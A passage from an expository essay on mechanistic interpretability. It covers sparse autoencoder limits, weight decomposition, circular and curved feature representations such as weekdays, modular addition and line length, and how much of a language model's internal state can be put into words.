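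These results are strong evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, since the directions had recognizable meanings and changing them had the expected effects. They do not establish the strong version. For instance, the model could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had directions for only about 60 per cent of them.

### The part left over

Subtracting the rebuilt vector from the original gives the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

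The errors are therefore not random noise, and enlarging the dictionary does not eliminate them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the half they could not predict, which they call nonlinear error, may be fundamentally different from the rest. If distributed representations have a part that can't be separated into features, nonlinear error is a natural place to look for it.

The nonlinear error may simply arise because the encoder misjudges the strengths, as it did for fur and wheels. But replacing the encoder's single step with a more careful search for the best strengths reduced the error only very slightly. Predicting the error from the outputs of a sparse autoencoder on an earlier layer reduced it further. Some of what looks unexplained at one layer can thus be recovered from directions that researchers have already found at another.

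### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

A larger dictionary also tends to divide broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The penalty on strengths encourages this. Suppose a network codes green as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a green square is (1, 1). With λ at 0.1, the penalty for describing it as green plus square is 0.2. If the dictionary has room for a separate direction for green squares, (0.71, 0.71), a single strength of 1.41 is enough, and the penalty falls to 0.14. Training can therefore produce a direction for the combination even though the network codes colour and shape separately.

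Smith had warned that if a network uses six directions to represent three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have a direction for every example in the training data, which would explain nothing. He compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why that isn't a number system.

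Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries converge on a complete list of the smallest features. They first inserted directions from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary, which showed that it was incomplete, while others could replace directions it already had. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a direction for Einstein broke down into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

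This experiment is good evidence that the directions in large dictionaries are not atomic. But it is strange evidence for irreducibility, because it breaks down directions that were supposed to have no parts.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Dictionaries of 131,000 directions, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more than those with the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

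Some of this disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks. If a group of inputs spreads evenly over a plane, one run might represent the plane with a horizontal and a vertical arrow, and another with two diagonal arrows. Each arrow from the first run would be at least 45 degrees from each arrow from the second, but both pairs describe the same plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In a model with artificial features, which they knew in advance, training could recover the plane or larger space that some features occupied without finding the same directions within it each time. In real models, the features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to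 rare details of spelling or wording. So a count of matching features, like the 30 per cent, probably understates how much two dictionaries have in common.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary probe on the activation vectors worked almost perfectly. A probe that could use only one direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 directions fit them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds of prompt.

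The team also reported that dictionaries missed some concepts and that directions often failed to respond to inputs that matched their apparent meaning. It still considered the method useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

These are good reasons to spend research time elsewhere, but they have less bearing on whether activation vectors can be decomposed. The ordinary probe is a direction, so its success means that the layer represented something close to harmful intent in a linearly accessible form and that the dictionaries failed to isolate it.

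### Taking apart the weights

A newer approach is to try to decompose the weights used to compute activation vectors, instead of the vectors themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026. The work builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which developed an earlier proposal by Braun and colleagues. They had suggested that the parts of a network should add up to its original weights, that as few parts as possible should be needed for any one input, and that each part should be simple.

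In Goodfire's version, each part of a weight matrix reads along one direction and writes along another. A part that reads along (1, 0) and writes (0, 2) turns the input (3, 5) into (0, 6). Training also requires that any combination of the parts an input doesn't need can be switched off, wholly or partly. To enforce this, an adversary searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The test is this strict because a decomposition could otherwise pass without revealing how the network works. It could contain one part for each training example and use only that part when the example came up, which would reproduce every output. But if the unneeded parts can be on or off in any combination, some of the parts made for other examples will be on and will make the output wrong.

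The test seems to prevent splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Only 2.7 per cent of the parts in the smallest weight decomposition had several matches in the largest. The figure was 57 per cent for the directions in one pair of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

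The main decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues had about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. Many had recognizable roles, such as one that responded to the word "it" and another that responded to forms of "to be". Attention to recent tokens was distributed over several heads in one layer, but the researchers could still identify a single part that extended across these heads. Removing it sharply reduced this attention, while removing other parts in the same matrix had little effect.

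They write that networks may look like "monolithic, irreducible transformations", but their results are a good reason to doubt that they are. The decomposition is still far from perfect. With only the needed parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The adversary could also still wreck the output by switching off a combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, if it had enough steps to find one.

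Perfect resistance to an adversary may not be the right goal. When features overlap, some weights connect them by accident, and a determined adversary can add up the tiny effects of many such weights. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for informal interpretability research, suggests that analysing a whole network may depend on whether researchers can ignore these accidental weights.

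The decomposition is also not unique. Parts found with one random seed had an average similarity of only 0.28 to their best matches from another seed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Before training, the average was 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way matched more closely across seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the range by tying each part of the weights to the activation features that it reads or writes. They have applied this to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large as Goodfire's.

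### Variables that many units share

Researchers who use dictionaries or weight decompositions don't specify the parts in advance. They can also start with a simple algorithm, guess that the network follows it, and look for its variables in the network. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) takes this approach with networks that had to keep track of quantities, for example by producing as many tokens as they had just seen. A program for this task would use a variable that counts up while the program reads tokens, counts down while it produces them, and stops at zero.

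To find such a variable, they used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a subspace, meaning a line, plane or larger flat space within the space of activation vectors, that carries the variable. For a single direction **v** of length one, the intervention replaces one run's vector **a** with

**a** + (**b** · **v** − **a** · **v**)**v**

where **b** is the vector from another run. This gives the first run the second run's value along **v** and leaves everything at right angles to **v** alone. If **v** carries the count, and the first run has counted three tokens and the second seven, the network should now produce seven. The proportion of swaps with the predicted result measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

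Grant and colleagues found number variables this way in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The variables appeared in subspaces rather than single units, and they were graded, unlike the exact symbols in a program. The match with the algorithm ranged from very close to absent, depending on the architecture, network size and task. Shallow transformers solved the tasks without keeping a running count.

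Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that such swaps can mislead. They used a toy network with three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect. For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but swaps in the value from 5 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units. The vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although neither of those two units affects the output in normal use.

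*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the inventors of the method, argues that the proposed test for illusions also rejects correct results. The third unit does carry the number, but the test removes the part of its direction that the output ignores. The swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit counts as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues add that in the GPT-2 experiment meant to show illusions in practice, at most 4.2 per cent of swaps in the relevant layers had the predicted result. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since they regularly see much higher figures, such as about 85 per cent in a study of the model Alpaca.

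Their reply shows that the test is faulty, but the toy case is still a useful warning. The network never produces (3, 2, 1) on its own, so a successful swap shows that researchers can control the output through a subspace, not that the network normally controls it that way. The recurrent networks are better evidence because their subspaces match a complete algorithm rather than just a single output. They also clearly show that a representation can be distributed over units and still have a separate part with a stable meaning.

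### Must everything a network knows be a feature?

Smith's main argument against the strong hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess player may have an internal picture of the board, but choosing a move from that picture is as hard as choosing it from the real board. If every step needed a further explicit representation, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must be able to act without one, using what Dennett called tacit knowledge.

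Smith's clearest case is the chess program AlphaZero. It may prefer one move to another because it searched many moves ahead and found that the first move led to better positions. The preference results from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be represented anywhere in the program.

He also doubts that features have to correspond to simple concepts. It is hard to say whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds. A network might also use something like a loop counter, which records how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a definite job, but nobody would discover it by looking at which inputs make the counter large.

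One reader of the essay doubted that any current technique could distinguish a network without the right directions from one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the model of single directions would count against the hypothesis, and gave features that need more than one dimension as an example. Another reader argued for directions on the grounds that if a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, there is a direction at right angles to the boundary between yes and no. That is plausible for features that a layer uses in this way, but a network doesn't have to decide everything in one layer. In a later review, Smith said that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He thought it more defensible to claim only that networks mostly work with directions, whatever those directions mean,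 but he was sceptical of that too.

Smith's argument counts against the claim that a list of features would completely describe a network, but it gives little support to the claim that distributed representations are indivisible. AlphaZero's search has no feature for the reason behind a move, yet a programmer can follow its steps one at a time. Knowledge that lies in a procedure may divide into stages of that procedure, which weight decomposition tries to recover.

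### Several decompositions or none?

Something can be reducible even if it breaks down in several ways that have no parts in common. The number 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, and both products reduce to 2 × 2 × 3, the only way to factor 12 into primes. Dictionaries may lack such a common foundation, as some factorizations do. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians still count 6 as reducible in this system, although none of these four factors can be factored further and the two products share no factors.

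Different decompositions can also be meaningful at the same time. For example, a city's postal districts and electoral wards have different boundaries, but each set covers the whole city, and each district or ward has a stable meaning. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about networks with the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies its input in two different ways at once, either of which a researcher could correctly describe.

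Conversely, something can have a unique decomposition without dividing into separately meaningful units. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) uses the fact that any numerical function of on-off units can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those units. For the staircase light, let 1 stand for a switch that is up or a light that is on, and −1 for the opposite. The light is then −1 times the product of the two switches. This formula is unique, but its only term involves both switches, so neither switch has a contribution of its own.

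Reing and colleagues use such products to find groups of units that matter jointly. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups, so they use an algorithm that discards most without checking each one. They point out that a distributed code can still be easy to read for someone who knows it. For example, a computer stores each letter as a joint pattern of eight bits, which anyone with the code table can look up.

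Disagreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds undermines the claim that a dictionary lists the features a model really uses, but it doesn't make a representation indivisible. Incompleteness is a more serious problem, because the parts of a decomposable whole must account for all of it. The nonlinear error is the best candidate so far for an indivisible remainder. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the error affects the network's output, that better methods don't keep reducing it, and that its parts have different effects together than they do separately. Engels and colleagues have already reduced it by using an earlier layer.

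## When meaning lies in a shape, is it lost in the parts?

Features that need more than one dimension are one of Lewis Smith's examples of what would count against the strong feature hypothesis. The days of the week are the standard case. Suppose a network places them evenly around a circle, with day *k* at (cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7) and Monday as day 0.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
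|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so both coordinates are needed to distinguish them. With both coordinates, "two days later" is also the same operation for every day, a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn, or about 103 degrees. The rotation replaces (*x*, *y*) with (−0.22*x* − 0.97*y*, 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*), which takes Tuesday to about (−0.90, 0.43), the position of Thursday.

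The second coordinate differs for all seven days, so it could serve as a label. But it would be a poor basis for calendar arithmetic, because no fixed change in it always corresponds to moving two days ahead. Going from Monday to Wednesday raises it by 0.97, while going from Tuesday to Thursday lowers it by 0.35.

### What makes a feature irreducible?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) formally defined "irreducible" features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions assigns a point in a space to each input it applies to. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two groups, **a** and **b**, that meet one of two conditions. The first is that the groups are statistically independent, so that *p*(**a**, **b**) = *p*(**a**) × *p*(**b**) and knowing one doesn't help predict the other,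 as might be true of latitude and longitude. The second is that the feature is a mixture of alternatives that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions than the whole feature, as with the breed of a dog. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes in two ways. The first measure is the amount of information the coordinates share at the rotation where they share least. In an ideal week with equally common days, they share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. The second measure is the largest share of the points that fits within a narrow straight band. For the ideal week, such a band covers no more than two of the seven days.

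They then grouped the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored them. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already identified by eye as circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

This sense of "irreducible" is much narrower than the claim that the cooperation of units is irreducible. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of many irreducible features, each in its own small space nearly perpendicular to the others. On this view, the weekday plane is one of the parts. Like a prime factor of a larger number, it can't be divided further, and a one-line formula describes it completely.

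Whether a feature counts as irreducible under this definition depends on the texts as well as the network. If the texts mentioned only towns around the shore of a round lake, latitude and longitude would trace a circle and become irreducible, without any change to the network. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't involve interventions.

### A network that adds by rotating

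Some networks calculate by rotation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, as on a clock with 113 hours. They didn't give the network a method, and when they examined its weights, they found that it gave each number a position on each of five circles.

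Each circle has a frequency *k*, and the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network that they analysed in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add *a* and *b*, it goes through four steps:

1. The embedding supplies the positions of both numbers, cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and hidden units multiply and combine these to get the position of the sum:
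   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from all five circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

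One circle would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At any frequency, some wrong answer lies only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

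Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in activity. Replacing those units' outputs with the formula's values increased the network's loss by only 3 per cent. The output weights use ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

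No unit stands for the number 7, and many pairs of inputs can produce the same output from a unit. The representation is thoroughly distributed, yet four lines of trigonometry explain it. A unit that looks meaningless alone has a definite role, which becomes clear once we know which circle the unit belongs to.

Nanda and colleagues explained how the networks they trained add, but later work suggests that other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers renamed the method "Clock" and found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. The number of frequencies also varies with the architecture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how two-layer networks learn such waves from random starting weights.

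### How a language model adds months

Large language models represent weekdays and months as circles, so they may also compute by rotation. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the same kind of circles but did no better than chance, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

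To test whether the two successful models used their circles, the researchers took the vector for the day in the question and moved it to another day's position on the circle. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one for the other day. They also tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral and found that the angle represented the day.

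These experiments are good evidence that the models get the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add on the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add this way. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

They used distributed alignment search, the same method that located counting variables in recurrent networks. They found the subspace that carries the result around layer 18, then copied its contents from the August question into an ordinary addition problem. The model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. It also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both mean September. Rotation around a circle of twelve months could not separate these sums, because both would end at the same point. Even when the model gave the wrong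 month, as it did for 20 months after October, the copied contents produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

The addition does involve circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months. It depends mostly on 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others reduced it to 86 per cent.

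Engels and colleagues were wrong to call the weekday and month circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, at least for the addition step in Llama 3.1. Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently, but their result shows that a shape can be present, and even affect the answer, without being what the model uses to calculate.

### Steering along a curve

A manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which related inputs lie. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that researchers who want to control a model should move its vectors along such manifolds rather than in straight lines. Its example is a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The vectors for the car's different positions form a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along this curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down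 the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the picture became garbled. Some straight paths also crossed another part of the curve, and the car suddenly appeared at the position corresponding to that part.

The ideal week shows why straight lines can fail. The line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre of the circle, where the vector hardly represents any day.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the vectors for each weekday and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. As they moved along the curve, the model's preferred answer changed through the days in calendar order. Along a straight line, the preference jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became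 more likely than any day. Distance along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output than straight-line distance did (0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages).

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so the ring alone doesn't show that the positions between the days carry meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved vectors around the ring in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, like a dial that clicks into seven positions. They suggest that steering in late layers looks smooth because little computation remains before the output.

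Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that might belong between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced shifts of up to 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by between one and two hours, so the model represents the hour separately from the day.

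Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In ordinary web text the vectors were more scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After correcting for that shift, the vectors formed seven clusters.

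The clicking pattern arises partly because the model's vocabulary has seven weekday words, although some of the pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues ignored those outputs. They also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so other manifolds may be more continuous.

Their result makes the weekdays an awkward example of irreducibility. Seven mutually exclusive states are much like dog breeds, which Engels and colleagues gave as an example of a reducible feature. On a literal reading of their formula, seven exact points are always a mixture, because a line can pass through Monday's point and miss the other six. Under the graded measures, the points need not count as a mixture, but irreducibility becomes a matter of degree.

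### Counting characters in a line

A quantity with many closely spaced values is a better test of whether models use curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

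The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A simple probe would have missed the curve, because it could predict the count almost perfectly from a single direction. Similarly, we can work out which step of a spiral staircase someone is on from their height above the ground, without learning that the staircase is a spiral.

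To test whether the model used the curve, researchers took a line that had no room for the next word, "aluminum", and replaced the six-dimensional part of the vector with its average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

One reason Gurnee and colleagues give for why a straight line would not work is that 150 counts would be hard to tell apart on it. Points on a line from the origin differ only in length, and transformers normalize length away before each layer. A curve can keep the counts at similar lengths but in different directions.

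The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head does this by rotating the curves for count and width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Their dot product is then highest just before the line is full. If count and width were single numbers, their product would keep growing, with no peak at the right place. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets and adds their outputs.

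The case that the model computes with this curve is much stronger than the case for the weekday ring. The curve also supports Smith's doubts about the strong hypothesis, since a single direction cannot do what the curve does. But the curve lies within a flat six-dimensional space, so it is compatible with a looser version of the hypothesis in which features occupy small subspaces.

### The rhyme curve in pieces

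A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with straight directions, but the curve may be hard to recognize from them. Goodfire found a manifold in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is near the other end. Goodfire then listed the 23 dictionary directions that reconstruct this manifold, with automatically generated labels. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, names beginning with "Sor-", human evolution and the sides of triangles, but none mentions rhyme.

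Seventeen of the 23 labels mention words or fragments containing "or", so a person who read them together might well suspect a common factor. Goodfire's description of the manifold as shattered into apparently unrelated pieces is therefore slightly too pessimistic. The list does lose the order, from perfect rhymes through near-rhymes to poor ones.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can capture a manifold. A small group of directions can span the space that contains the whole manifold, as two perpendicular arrows span the plane of the weekday circle. Alternatively, many directions can tile the manifold, each responding only to one stretch of it. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes strengths, which suits tiling because tiling needs only a few active directions for each input.

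Gurnee and colleagues found ten directions that tile the line-position curve in this way, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. At most counts two directions are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. All ten together reconstruct the curve well, apart from slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten directions and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say that using the directions carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple object into many interacting pieces.

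Breaking the representation into pieces nevertheless helped them find the curve. They had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The dictionary directions showed them what the model was tracking.

### What does division change?

The shapes are qualitative in the structural sense, since rotating the weekday plane changes the days' coordinates but not their order around the circle. But a structure researchers can draw may contain more than the model uses. The order of the days in the weekday ring is in the model's own vectors, but researchers added the smooth arcs between them by fitting a curve. The line-position curve is also quantitative, since it represents a number the model uses to work out how much space is left.

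Whether the shapes are indivisible depends on where one divides them. Within the ideal weekday plane, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the other. Lowering the first coordinate from 0.62 to −0.90 moves Tuesday to a point whose angle is closest to Thursday's, but it moves Sunday to a point whose angle is closest to Friday's. The two switches of the staircase light interact in the same way. But one cannot tell from a single switch whether the light is on, whereas a day's coordinates carry some meaning separately, since the first measures how close the day is to Monday.

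This dependence is still weaker than the kind Bergson claimed, in which dividing a whole changes it. Tuesday's vector can be split into 0.62 and 0.78, and putting the two numbers back together restores it exactly. The day is lost only if one of the numbers is discarded. The plane can also be separated from other parts of the vector, which is why Gupta and colleagues could change the hour by moving outside the plane.

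The line-position curve is more like a melody, which can have a quality that none of its notes has. Gurnee and colleagues found that each important attention head in the model's first layer contributes something close to a straight line. The curve appears only when the model adds the heads' outputs together, and the researchers learned how it arises by looking at each head separately.

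## How much of a representation can be put into words?

Research on line breaking has described in words how the model tracks its position in a line. Whether the model itself could have reported that position is a separate question. Experiments can now measure both what researchers can describe and what the model can report.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He also described a police method that seemed to contradict this, in which witnesses put together a reasonable likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi replied that the witnesses had still known more than they could tell before they saw the pictures, and that they couldn't explain how they matched a picture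 to a remembered nose. Even so, part of what they had lacked was a vocabulary, which the pictures supplied.

### Beliefs, desires and maps

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes describing the states of AI systems in whole sentences. He wants to explain the systems by their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards something that can be true or false. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The description must also specify the attitude, because believing that banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from having that as a goal.

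The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He locates active attitudes in the activations and dormant ones in the weights, so a log based only on activation vectors would miss any belief not in use.

Chalmers doubts that ordinary terms can fully describe representations. He accepts the Churchlands' point that "belief" and "desire" are crude, and expects researchers to refine or replace them. He also accepts that some representations aren't structured like sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be accurate or inaccurate, but its content may be better specified as a spatial structure than as a sentence. He counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes.

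This keeps maps within the programme, but it weakens the link with words. A map of 20 towns fixes 190 distances, and each can be stated in its own sentence. Few people who heard all 190 sentences would recognize the coastline the towns lie on, although a computer could redraw the layout from those sentences.

### Directions for words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues tried to find the part of a model's activity that it can report by looking for directions that dispose the model to say particular words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

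A small change to an activation vector alters the vectors that the model computes afterwards, and so changes how likely it is to output each word, immediately or later. In a single text, this effect mixes a general tendency to output "spider", for example, with effects specific to how spiders figure in that text. The researchers therefore averaged the effect over 1,000 texts, which gave one matrix per layer. They call this the Jacobian lens. Combined with the model's output weights, it gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. The tokens whose directions have the highest dot products with an activation vector are the words that the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

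There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough token directions could be combined to rebuild almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted as verbalizable only the part that a few of these directions can rebuild with positive strengths, much as a sparse autoencoder uses a few directions from its dictionary. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions typically did better than random directions, but they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

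The share looks smaller than it might because variance is a squared quantity. A perpendicular component with 10 per cent of a vector's squared length is 32 per cent as long as the vector. More importantly, a small component can have a large effect, which the researchers tested by swapping one word's direction for another's.

The model completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" isn't in the text, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model answered "6". In 50 such questions with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

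Directions chosen for their effect on words could be expected to affect what the model said next, so the researchers also represented the middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied the same thing. They split this vector into a part that word directions could rebuild, which had roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. When the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, swapping the rest succeeded in 6 per cent of questions, so most of its effect had passed through the word directions later on.

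Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to a global workspace, the neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can use. Their lens gives only an approximate list of what the workspace contains. It picks out only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. When "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the lens doesn't show how they are related, so it doesn't identify the propositions Chalmers wants. Some of its lists make no sense, and in the first third of the layers most are noise. The 10 per cent is the share for which this method finds words, and the model may be able to report more.

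### Using a count without naming it

Another of their experiments shows that some of what lies outside the verbalizable part is easy to put into words. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a question about the passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model had the language's name available in every case, but didn't need it to write in the language.

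Line breaking gives a clearer case, because no numbers appeared among the model's most active word directions while it continued a passage with a fixed line width. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, however, the numbers appeared and it answered "46". The same swap then changed the answer to "65". The model can therefore use the count without words and put it into words when a question requires it.

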